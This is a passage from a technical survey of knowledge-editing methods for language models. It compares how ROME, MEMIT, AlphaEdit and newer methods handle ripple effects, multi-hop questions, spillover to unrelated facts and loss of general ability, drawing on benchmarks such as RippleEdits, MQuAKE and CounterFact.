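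The two sides disagree less than they appear to about whether to trust models for facts. Meng and colleagues already warned in the ROME paper that language models should not be an authoritative source of facts in critical settings. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) accepts many of the criticisms but objects that the studies behind them lack shared datasets, objectives and standards, which makes their findings hard to compare.

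### Which measurements survive the objection

Editing a model to say that Marie Curie was born in Lyon should not make it worse at telling a favorable film review from an unfavorable one, judging grammar, or writing a paragraph without repeating one word over and over. A drop in these abilities is damage however one defines the consequences of a fact, so the evidence on collapse does not depend on that definition.

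Changes to distant facts can be counted as errors almost as safely. When Nishi and colleagues inserted a false fact into one ring of their artificial world, the model lost much of its knowledge of a separate ring, which the edit gave no reason to change. Most of the locality prompts in CounterFact are sound for the same reason. Percy Snow's position, for example, has no bearing on that of other linebackers. A few prompts are debatable. If an edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, a careful reader might also reconsider Marie Curie's, because the two shared a Nobel Prize in physics. But these few prompts can't explain why fine-tuning reduced GPT-J's locality so much more than ROME did.

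Missed ripple effects vary more, because some consequences of an edit are certain if familiar facts stay fixed, while others are only likely. Pinter and Elhadad repeat an example of a certain one from earlier work, in which an edit gives the actor Johnny Depp a son named Jack, who must then be a sibling of Depp's daughter Lily-Rose. The effect of a birthplace on a native language is only likely, and a benchmark that accepts a single answer in such cases partly measures its builders' assumptions. Testers can avoid some of this by checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and testers don't have to decide which.

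Hase and colleagues suggest editing in real events from after a model's training data ends, because testers can look up most of the consequences. They caution that such edits may not represent the correction of older mistakes, where the model has misunderstood something from the start.

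## Whether the consequences of an edited fact follow

Some edits should clearly change a model's answers to other questions. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also give a new answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Two benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, test whether edited models give such answers. On both, models that could repeat a new fact often failed questions that depended on it.

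### Six kinds of consequence in RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, the test set in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, from 4,000 edits based on Wikidata. Half were real facts that had only recently entered the database. For the other half, they replaced the answer to an existing fact with another of the same type, such as London for the capital of France. A thousand of these false edits concerned randomly chosen subjects, and a thousand concerned subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. The researchers wrote logical rules by hand for 54 relations and used them to generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

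The questions fall under six criteria. The examples below come from an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the recent, random and popular edits.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is Nicholas's sibling | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
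| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | – | – | – |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | – | – | – |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

Subject aliasing was the easiest criterion, with scores of at least 86.8% for every combination of model and method. Preservation scores varied widely. MEMIT scored 20% on random edits and 100% on the other two groups, but there was only about one preservation question for every two edits.

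These scores are low even though the test was favorable. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model got right before the edit. In the last row, which measures spillover, about three in five facts about the edited subject changed when they should have stayed the same. The usual locality prompts miss this because they are about other subjects.

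After ROME edits to GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, which have more facts connected to them.

The best results came from a baseline that changed no weights and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On the random edits, the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 82.5% over the six criteria with this prompt and 48.7% after ROME. GPT-NeoX scored 81.0% and 58.3%, and GPT-3, tested only with the prompt, scored 90.3%. LLaMA could work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, so a lack of reasoning ability does not fully explain its failures after ROME. GPT-3 still had trouble with logical generalization, where it scored between 31% and 69%, partly because it often declined to answer.

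Some of the answers the benchmark requires are debatable, because it isn't clear what should follow from an edit. In the Prince example, his mother is supposed to stay the same when he is given a new sibling, but under one of the benchmark's rules, siblings have the same mother.

### Longer chains in MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on questions that link two, three or four facts. One question asks for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because the creator is Andrew Stanton and his employer, Pixar, is based there. Two edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing. ChatGPT wrote three wordings of each question, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly.

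The test used only questions built from chains of facts that GPT-J could recall individually. Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of these multi-step questions. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that depended on them. The figures were 96.2% and 7.0% for MEMIT, and 73.2% and 8.0% for MEND. A second dataset used real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as new heads of government. ROME and MEMIT both wrote every new fact successfully, but GPT-J correctly answered only 0.3% of the multi-step questions after either method.

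The next table breaks down the results on the false edits by chain length. GPT-J got these scores with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes examples of reasoning written out before the answer.

| GPT-J | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 39.5% | 31.1% | 52.4% |
| ROME | 37.3% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| MEMIT | 23.3% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| MEND | 11.3% | 13.4% | 9.6% |

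The unedited model did best on four-step questions, so longer questions were not harder in themselves. Longer chains also contained more edits. About half of the two-step chains had a single edit. Among the four-step chains, 7% had a single edit and 43% had four. Some of the decline with length may therefore come from having to edit several facts correctly at once.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods were "hard coding" new facts into the model without integrating them with the rest of its knowledge.

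### Why the second step fails

An edit may not affect the answer to a two-step question if the question doesn't name the intermediate entity, as in "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" Suppose someone uses ROME to change the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain in GPT-J. The edit attaches the new location to the key that GPT-J produces at layer 5 when it processes "Burj Khalifa". If the model identifies the tallest building as the Burj Khalifa only after layer 5, it doesn't produce that key in the edited layer, so the edit doesn't affect the answer.

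Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where unedited models take each step in answering questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To see which entity a vector represented, they copied it into a second prompt that led the model to name and describe the entity. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 40 layers, John Lennon first became readable at the word "Imagine", around layer 8 on average, and Yoko Ono became readable later, at the end of the prompt, around layer 17. The method detected the middle entity (John Lennon in this example) in only 49% of the questions that this model answered correctly, so the model may also have other ways to reach an answer.

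Biran and colleagues also looked at questions that a model failed even though it knew both facts. In four of six models, the middle entity appeared in a later layer on average in these cases than in the successful ones. To give the model more layers for the second step, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one. In up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is an upper limit, because they picked the best layers for each question afterward. The result still suggests that the late layers often lack a fact that earlier layers can supply.

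If so, the best layer to edit should depend on whether a question uses the new fact first or second. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with ROME on GPT-J, using 240 questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second. They prompted the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. "Direct" is the share of reworded questions about the edited fact itself to which the model gave the new answer.

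| Layers edited | Edited fact first: direct | Two-step | Edited fact second: direct | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

Editing an early layer worked better when the edited fact was the first step of a two-step question, and editing a late layer worked better when it was the second. This pattern remains after allowing for direct accuracy, which is how often the model gave the new fact when asked directly. When the edited fact came first, two-step accuracy was 31% of direct accuracy at layer 5 and 10% at layer 20, a smaller gap than in the raw scores. When it came second, the figures were 5% and 36%, a larger gap than in the raw scores. Late edits have low direct accuracy because a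 subject's key depends more on the wording at late layers. The average cosine similarity between a subject's keys in two wordings fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

No single layer suits both kinds of question, so He and colleagues copied each edit into six layers. Average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the side effects were severe. On 100 CounterFact edits, locality (how well facts outside the edit are preserved) fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the fluency score fell from 621 to 290.

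Copying the edit also made the model more likely to stop partway through the chain and wrongly give the new fact itself as the final answer. With one edited layer, this happened in 30% of the cases where the right answer would otherwise have come first. With six layers, it happened in 56%, compared with 3% in the unedited model.

If missing keys are the explanation, accuracy should rise when the model writes out its reasoning, because the words "Burj Khalifa" then appear in the text and give the edited layer the right key. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, written reasoning raised GPT-J's accuracy after ROME from 7.4% to 19.9%, while the unedited model gained nothing. On two-step questions, the edited model came close to the unedited one. But after MEMIT, which edits layers close to ROME's, accuracy rose only from 7.0% to 11.8%, so missing keys cannot be the whole explanation.

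Written reasoning helps prompt-based editing as well. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) put the new fact in the prompt together with five worked examples that break a question into steps. GPT-J then answered 81.7% of MQuAKE's questions about false edits correctly, compared with 67.2% when the prompt contained only the new fact. The worked examples came from MQuAKE, which may have raised the score. On RippleEdits, GPT-J scored 47.5% with the worked examples, slightly less than the 50.2% it scored after being edited with MEMIT.

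### Gradient similarity

Two-step questions are only one kind of consequence. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a measure that would predict which consequences follow in general. Let $q_x$ and $a_x$ be the prompt and answer for the fact to be edited, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ those for a related fact. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

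$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Each gradient lists how much the probability of an answer would change if each weight $\theta$ changed slightly. A small training step of size $\eta$ that makes $a_x$ more probable changes the probability of $a_y$ by approximately

$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x)\cdot\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)$$

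The two answers become more or less likely together when their gradients point the same way, and barely affect each other when the gradients are perpendicular. GradSim is only a rough guide to the effects of an edit, because ROME does not take a small step along the gradient, and because GradSim uses the old answers while the edit writes a new one.

Qin and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, mostly with the popular edits from RippleEdits. They measured success by how many of 50 sampled responses contained the right new answer, and by how much the edit raised that answer's log-probability. GradSim correlated positively with success, by up to 0.85. However, the data formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits, so part of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters. GradSim showed no significant correlation on questions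 whose answers should have stayed the same. It resembles the vector similarity that Baser and colleagues used to study unintended changes. Both measures correlate with the effects of an edit but may not cause them.

Three failures illustrate the idea. In the running example, the editor changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian.

- Transfer across languages: when Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, in one language, the new fact rarely appeared in the other. GradSim between the two versions was close to zero.
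- Negation: the edited models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". GradSim between a fact and its negation was very high.
- Over-rippling: asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the edited model answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic". GradSim was higher for the wrong answer than for the right one.

Their abstract links all three failures to low GradSim, but this is true only of the first. In the other two, the edit carried over to a prompt where the new answer was wrong.

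There is a simpler explanation for these two failures in how ROME works. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so its vector at "DiCaprio" cannot depend on the words that follow. Prompts that continue with "is a citizen of", "is not a citizen of" or "speaks" all produce the same key at that position. The edited layer therefore adds the full change toward "Syria" in all three cases, and only later layers can distinguish the prompts.

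### Editing the consequences too

A single edit rarely carries over to its consequences, so some newer methods also work out the consequences and write them into the model. ChainEdit finds them with logical rules, and GLAME uses a knowledge graph, a network of entities and relations. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such methods and proposed one called JNO. They gave every method the edit, a list of consequences generated with logical rules, and a list of nearby facts to preserve.

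JNO plans the values for the edit and all its consequences together. For keys $k_i$, new values $v_i$ and new answers $o_i^\ast$, it minimizes

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^\ast \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

The first term makes the new answers probable. The second limits the size of each change, more strictly when $d_i$ is large, which means that the key points in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact to preserve. The third keeps two values close when their keys are close, and $s_{ij}$ grows as the keys get closer. A single matrix would have to change a great deal to give nearly identical keys very different values, and that would disturb other facts. JNO then writes the planned values with AlphaEdit's projection. If the edit or more than one of its consequences still looks unlikely to succeed, JNO refuses the request.

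Huang and colleagues applied 839 of the popular RippleEdits edits to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 in successive batches of ten:

| Method | Reliability | Logical generalization | Reasoning | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 37.3% | 58.2% | 36.1% |
| MEMIT | 95.2% | 58.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 43.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 43.2% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
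| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 98.9% | 62.7% | 47.5% | 67.1% | 55.6% |
| GLAME | 98.7% | 63.1% | 48.6% | 65.3% | 56.3% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Adding ChainEdit's logical rules to AlphaEdit recovered only two to five points more of the consequences than AlphaEdit alone, but caused no extra spillover to other facts about the subject. JNO recovered 11 to 15 points more than AlphaEdit alone and also reduced this spillover. Its reliability was lower, however, because it refused 3.7% of the requests. Without the option to refuse, its reliability was 98.9%, but logical generalization fell to 66.4% and relation specificity to 66.5%. Refusing 3.7% of the edits can directly change an average by at most 3.7 points, so some of the benefit of refusing must have come from protecting other edits in the sequence.

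Because these results depend on the list of consequences, they show that an editor can write more of the consequences into a model, but not that the model derives them from the new fact. Even with the list, JNO left more than a quarter of the logical consequences wrong. The synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used also stated the background and implications of each false fact, which may be why their models used those facts in other tasks.

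### Separate, shared or overridden storage

The two-step results are evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in one place in the model. An unedited model can use a fact about John Lennon when the prompt names him, and often also when it takes several layers to work out who he is. The later layers must therefore have their own copy of the fact or another way to reach it. This is compatible with Meng and colleagues, who proposed only that any middle layer could store a fact. Different facts may still be stored largely separately. If a fact and its consequences usefully shared most of their weights, editors would not need to write the consequences one by one.

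GradSim is evidence that facts share some weights, but the sharing follows wording more closely than logic. Editing a fact moves its negation in the same direction, when it should move the opposite way, and hardly moves its translation, which means the same thing. The comparison by Huang and colleagues doesn't support a fixed trade-off between carrying over consequences and leaving other facts alone, which the shared-weights view might lead one to expect. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit carried over 66.8% of the consequences and disturbed 71.2% of the facts that should have stayed the same, while GLAME carried over 68.2% and disturbed only 54.5%.

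The override view best fits the failure at the second step, because later layers can keep using the old fact when an edit changes only an early layer. He et al. also report that the old answer was still among the ten most probable next tokens after 46% of edits. This is weak evidence, because a common answer such as "Paris" might rank that high for any landmark.

If an edit left the old fact fully intact, a model that missed a consequence should usually give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave to RippleEdits questions after ROME edits. Only 20.5% were the old answer. Another 45% were evasive, such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and the remaining 34.5% were otherwise incorrect or unrelated to the question. The share of old answers would probably be higher for consequences alone, because RippleEdits also includes questions to which the old answer is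 correct, so it can't be among the wrong answers to those. Still, the many evasive and unrelated answers suggest that an edit often disrupts the model's ability to produce the old answer without enabling it to produce the new one.

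## Which unrelated facts change, and whether this can be predicted

An edit can change facts that have no logical connection to it, but whether testers notice depends on which facts they ask about and how they word the prompts. On ordinary CounterFact prompts, a single MEMIT edit lowers GPT-J's locality by only about one point. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) changed the prompts slightly and found a far larger drop.

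### Stating the edited fact before the question

The CounterFact+ test puts a sentence stating the edited fact before each locality prompt. Suppose an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. An ordinary locality prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is". CounterFact+ puts "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" before it, and the right answer is still French.

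The table gives locality after single edits. Constrained fine-tuning trains one layer and limits how far each weight can move.

| Model and method | Ordinary prompts | Edited sentence first |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL** | | |
| Unedited | 78% | 52% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| **GPT-J** | | |
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
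| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

Part of the drop occurs even without editing. The new prompts contain the wrong answer, and language models tend to repeat recent words, so even the unedited GPT-J lost 20 points. But editing made the drop much larger. ROME lowered GPT-J's score by 4 points on the ordinary prompts and 30 on the new ones, while MEMIT lowered it by 1 and 23. After ROME, GPT-2 XL failed on 86% of the new prompts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Constrained fine-tuning did best on the new prompts, though its edits carry over to rewordings less well than those of ROME and MEMIT.

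Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the problem "loud facts". In one of their examples, they used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. When the Louvre was mentioned first, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

After an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the Louvre can make the model more likely to answer "Rome" even when the next sentence is about something else. Overlap between the keys of different subjects cannot fully explain this, because the Louvre's own key is present whenever the text mentions the Louvre. The edited layer then returns a value that favors "Rome", and attention in later layers can probably copy that value to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. If so, this kind of spillover would remain even if the keys of all subjects were perfectly orthogonal.

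The usual score compares only two answers, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of token $w$ before the edit and $P^\ast(w)$ the probability after it. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P^\ast(w)}$$

which is zero if the edit changes nothing. In GPT-J, putting the edited sentence first raised this divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning. The measure also registers changes to third answers. After the Louvre edit, for example, a mention of the museum made "Vatican" more likely as well as "Rome".

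### Other facts about the same subject

CounterFact also has no locality prompts for other facts about the edited subject. In the RippleEdits tests, such facts often changed when they should have stayed the same.

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured this effect in models whose facts they had chosen. They created 200 entities and 50 relations, gave each entity and relation five interchangeable names, and linked the entities in two networks. In the uniform network, every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked. In the uneven network, a few entities had many links and most had few, as in the real world. They then trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on three-token statements (subject, relation, object). The models recalled at least 99% of the facts.

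One experiment used ROME to replace the object of one fact with a new entity, then checked whether the model kept its other facts. A fact counted as kept if the right answer was still the model's top prediction.

| Network and model | Same subject: kept | Same subject: right answer above the edit's answer | Same relation, other subjects: kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 6 layers | 57.2% | 76.8% | 100.0% |
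| Uniform, 12 layers | 39.6% | 89.8% | 99.8% |
| Uniform, 24 layers | 35.9% | 84.0% | 99.1% |
| Uneven, 6 layers | 47.6% | 82.7% | 99.9% |
| Uneven, 12 layers | 24.8% | 82.3% | 99.9% |
| Uneven, 24 layers | 16.5% | 48.9% | 99.8% |

These edits would have scored nearly perfectly on a locality test that used only other subjects, although they destroyed between 43% and 83% of what the models knew about the edited subject. The usual comparison between the right answer and the edit's answer would also have missed much of the damage. In the 12-layer model of the uniform network, the right answer still ranked above the edit's answer for 90% of the facts about the subject, but it was the top prediction for only 40%, so a third answer had moved to the top for about half of these facts.

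This damage is hard to avoid in this set-up because each statement starts with the subject. A given name therefore has the same key in every statement, and ROME changes the value that all of them use. In ordinary English, different words can come before the subject, so the keys differ somewhat, but the problem also occurs in larger models. In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 edits to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and paired each with one fact about the same subject and one unrelated fact. Under ROME, AlphaEdit and two other methods, facts about the same subject were markedly more likely to change than unrelated facts.

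AlphaEdit protects the values of other keys, so it cannot help when two facts share the edited key. In that case, the editor has to control what changes within the value. Zhang and colleagues try to do this with DiKE, which trains a small network to split the subject's vector into one part for the fact being edited and another for the remaining facts about the subject. During training, the model must recover the edited relation's answer from the first part and answers to other relations from the second, and the two parts together must reproduce the original vector. The editor then searches for a change to the first part only, and computes a rank-one update that changes the second part as little as possible. According to the abstract, DiKE preserves other facts about the subject substantially better than earlier methods and is about as good at making the edit. If so, the editing method causes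 part of the damage to those other facts, as we would expect if facts are stored separately.

### Which of the subject's facts are at risk

Takahashi and colleagues also looked for differences between the facts that changed and those that didn't. In all six models, the relations of the changed facts were on average more similar to the edited relation than those of the unchanged facts. In the six-layer model of the uniform network, for example, the average similarity was 0.59 for changed facts and 0.49 for the rest. An editor can compute this similarity before making the edit. The changed facts also scored higher on a measure of distortion, the change in the model's final vector divided by the change in the subject's vector. But computing distortion requires the edited model, so it can't be used to predict which facts an edit will change.

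The number of links a subject had strongly predicted total damage in the uneven network, with rank correlations from 0.82 to 0.94. This is close to simple counting, because an edit mainly damages facts about its own subject, and a subject with more links has more facts that can be damaged. In the uniform network, where subjects differed less in their number of links, the correlations were only about 0.3.

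Takahashi and colleagues computed how strongly the weight change affected the edited layer's output for different facts. For facts about other subjects that shared only the relation with the edited fact, the average effect was 20% to 80% as large as for facts about the edited subject. The models still kept at least 99% of these facts, so a large disturbance in one layer doesn't always change the answer.

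### Distance between facts

A tester might try to predict spillover to other subjects by looking at facts close to the edited one in a knowledge graph, where two facts are neighbors if they share an entity. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compared this closeness with the similarity of the facts' vectors inside GPT-2 XL. The study used about 30,000 facts from Wikidata and recorded the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gives a sentence a lower probability.

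After 200 MEMIT edits to randomly chosen facts, perplexity rose by an average of 1.1 for immediate neighbors in the knowledge graph and 4.1 for facts unconnected to the edits. When neighbors were chosen by vector similarity instead, perplexity rose more for immediate neighbors (1.5) than for unconnected facts (0.9). The pattern was less regular for other methods and numbers of edits, and ROME damaged the model so badly after 50 edits that comparisons by distance were of little use. Wang and colleagues concluded that distance in the knowledge graph has no consistent relation to damage.

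### CLaRE

Baser and colleagues developed the idea into a measure called CLaRE, which an editor can compute for any two facts before changing the model. It uses the vector at the last token of each fact's subject, taken from the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important for facts. This is the ninth layer in GPT-J and Llama 3 and the 18th in GPT-2 XL. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors for two facts, then

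$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j) = \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

They gathered 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from MQuAKE, RippleEdits and a third collection. For each of the three models, they chose 1,000 pairs, each with a fact to edit and a control fact that should not change. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and with PRUNE and RECT, which restrain the weight update.

They measured the change to each control fact as the distance between the model's logits before and after the edit, and as the absolute change in the log-probability of the fact's original answer. Logits are the scores from which a model computes the probabilities of all tokens. The table shows the range of rank correlations between similarity and change across the five editing methods. A correlation of 1 would mean that pairs with a higher similarity always changed more. GradSim, the gradient similarity that Qin and colleagues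 introduced, is included for comparison.

| Model | CLaRE, logits | GradSim, logits | CLaRE, answer | GradSim, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |

CLaRE did better in every comparison and needs far less storage. For Llama 3, it stores about 16 kilobytes per fact, while GradSim stores a gradient of about 32 gigabytes. But the Llama 3 correlations are uncertain, because Baser and colleagues report correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for the same layer in a separate analysis of different layers, which used the same pairs and logit measure.

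The correlations for answers are also more informative than those for logits, because adding the same number to every logit changes their distance from the original logits but not the probabilities. Neither measure shows how many control facts the model got wrong after the edit.

### How much of this follows from the algebra

Such a correlation is partly built into the editing methods, because a rank-one edit changes the values for other keys in proportion to their weighted overlap with the edited key. If two subjects' input vectors to the edited layer point in the same direction, normalization makes them nearly identical, so their keys are nearly identical too. The edit then changes both values by the same amount, regardless of what the model knows about the subjects. Greater disturbance to facts with a cosine near 1 than to facts with a cosine near 0 is therefore expected.

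CLaRE differs slightly from that overlap. It is the cosine of the layer's output vectors, without the weighting by $C$, and it also predicts changes from methods that edit several layers. Comparing CLaRE with the weighted overlap would show how much of the correlation the algebra explains, but Baser and colleagues compared CLaRE only with GradSim.

Their choice of pairs probably also raised the correlations. They made edits with AlphaEdit, then selected pairs that covered the whole range of logit changes, from slight to severe. Most pairs in the full collection have a cosine between 0.2 and 0.6, and facts with a cosine below about 0.7 barely changed. In a random sample, most control facts would therefore have changed very little, and their ranking by size of change would be mostly noise.

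Above 0.7, the changes grew sharply but also varied more. When an edit to GPT-2 XL moved the capital of Denmark to London, the model's answer for the capital of Sweden hardly changed, although the two facts had a cosine of 0.88. Baser and colleagues list this among several pairs with high similarity and minimal effects, but the effects on some of the other pairs are not minimal. After an edit to Germany's official language in Llama 3, the log-probability of "Polish" as Poland's official language changed by 1.43, which is a factor of about four in probability if the logarithms are natural. Overall, a low score is good evidence that a fact is safe, but facts with high scores are only at risk and may not change.

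The algebra cannot determine which facts lie close together in a trained model. In GPT-J, the vector for Kate Winslet's citizenship has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of 1,257 other facts in the collection, and the other facts with the most such neighbors also concern actors and singers. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, the facts with the most neighbors mostly concern countries, and no fact has more than 296 neighbors in GPT-2 XL or 89 in Llama 3. These are counts of similar vectors, not of measured damage, although Baser and colleagues write that each of these facts "affects" its neighbors. In one GPT-J cluster of 1,149 facts, 88% of the links between similar facts joined different subjects.

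The models seem to group facts by the kind of subject. This fits the view that facts share weights, and the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that new subjects with realistic names caused the most forgetting. However, ordinary cosine similarity may overstate the overlap that matters for editing, because ROME's weighting by $C$ has the same effect as the whitening that made keys nearly perpendicular in measurements by Hu and colleagues.

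One way to test whether similarity causes the damage would be to protect the facts with the highest scores and see whether the spillover shrinks. Baser and colleagues proposed this protection but did not try it. Wang and colleagues tried something close to it. After each edit to GPT-2 XL, they took the affected facts most similar to the edited one and wrote the original answers back into the model. Repairing the top five facts reduced the average damage, but extending the repair to the top ten increased it slightly again, so the repairs had side effects too.

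### Points around a fact

All these tests need a list of facts to check. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do without one in *Beyond Local Edits*. Their test, EVK-Bench, converts each token in an edit's prompt into its input vector, then adds random noise to the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. The resulting vectors do not correspond to any sentence, so they have no right answer. The test feeds the same noisy vectors to the model before and after the edit and takes the cosine between the two final internal vectors. This score, called embedding stability, is 100 if the edit changes nothing. A similar score, text stability, uses real prompts that relate to the edited fact but have no single right answer.

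They created 6,000 noisy inputs from 2,000 CounterFact prompts. After 1,000 edits, the scores were as follows:

| Model and method | Locality, CounterFact | Locality, zsRE | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL** | | | | |
| Unedited | 78.7% | 24.7% | 100 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 67.6% | 26.3% | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 25.9% | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| **Llama 3 (8B)** | | | | |
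| Unedited | 90.0% | 32.0% | 100 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 70.1% | 32.9% | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2% | 32.8% | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| **GPT-J** | | | | |
| Unedited | 83.9% | 27.0% | 100 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 70.8% | 28.0% | 83.7 | 75.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.6% | 28.3% | 87.1 | 83.4 |

EVK-Bench contrasts most clearly with zsRE, whose locality score did not fall after MEMIT or AlphaEdit even though the models' internal vectors had changed considerably. CounterFact's locality score did fall, and on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J it put the two methods in the same order as EVK-Bench. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit's locality score was seven points higher than MEMIT's but its embedding stability was no better, so it protected the dataset's neighboring subjects better without reducing the change around the edited prompts.

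Some of that change may be desirable. A successful edit should carry over to rewordings, and a prompt with a little noise may be closer to a rewording than to an unrelated fact. A low stability score could then reflect good generalization, but Liu and colleagues treat all change around the prompt as unwanted drift. A cosine of 0.83 also does not measure how many answers became wrong.

Their second experiment gives some support to both readings. They added a penalty to AlphaEdit that discourages changes to the model's predictions on noisy versions of the edited prompt. On Llama 3, this raised locality on CounterFact from 77.2% to 80.0%, so the noisy inputs carry information about real neighboring facts, but generalization fell from 91.8% to 90.4%. In separate runs on the same model, a tenfold stronger penalty raised locality from 78.3% to 80.5% but lowered generalization from 90.4% to 89.4%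 and reliability from 99.3% to 98.1%.

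## What happens to general abilities as edits accumulate

The early papers on editing rarely tested general abilities. In 2024 several groups tested them during long sequences of edits and found that the abilities declined. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists summarization, question answering and inference between sentences as affected tasks, citing *Model Editing Can Hurt General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues) and other work.

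*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* used ROME to write 1,000 CounterFact facts, one after another, into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The researchers repeated this with four random samples of facts. About every ten edits, they tested the model on sentiment classification, paraphrase detection, inference and grammatical judgment, with 200 examples of each.

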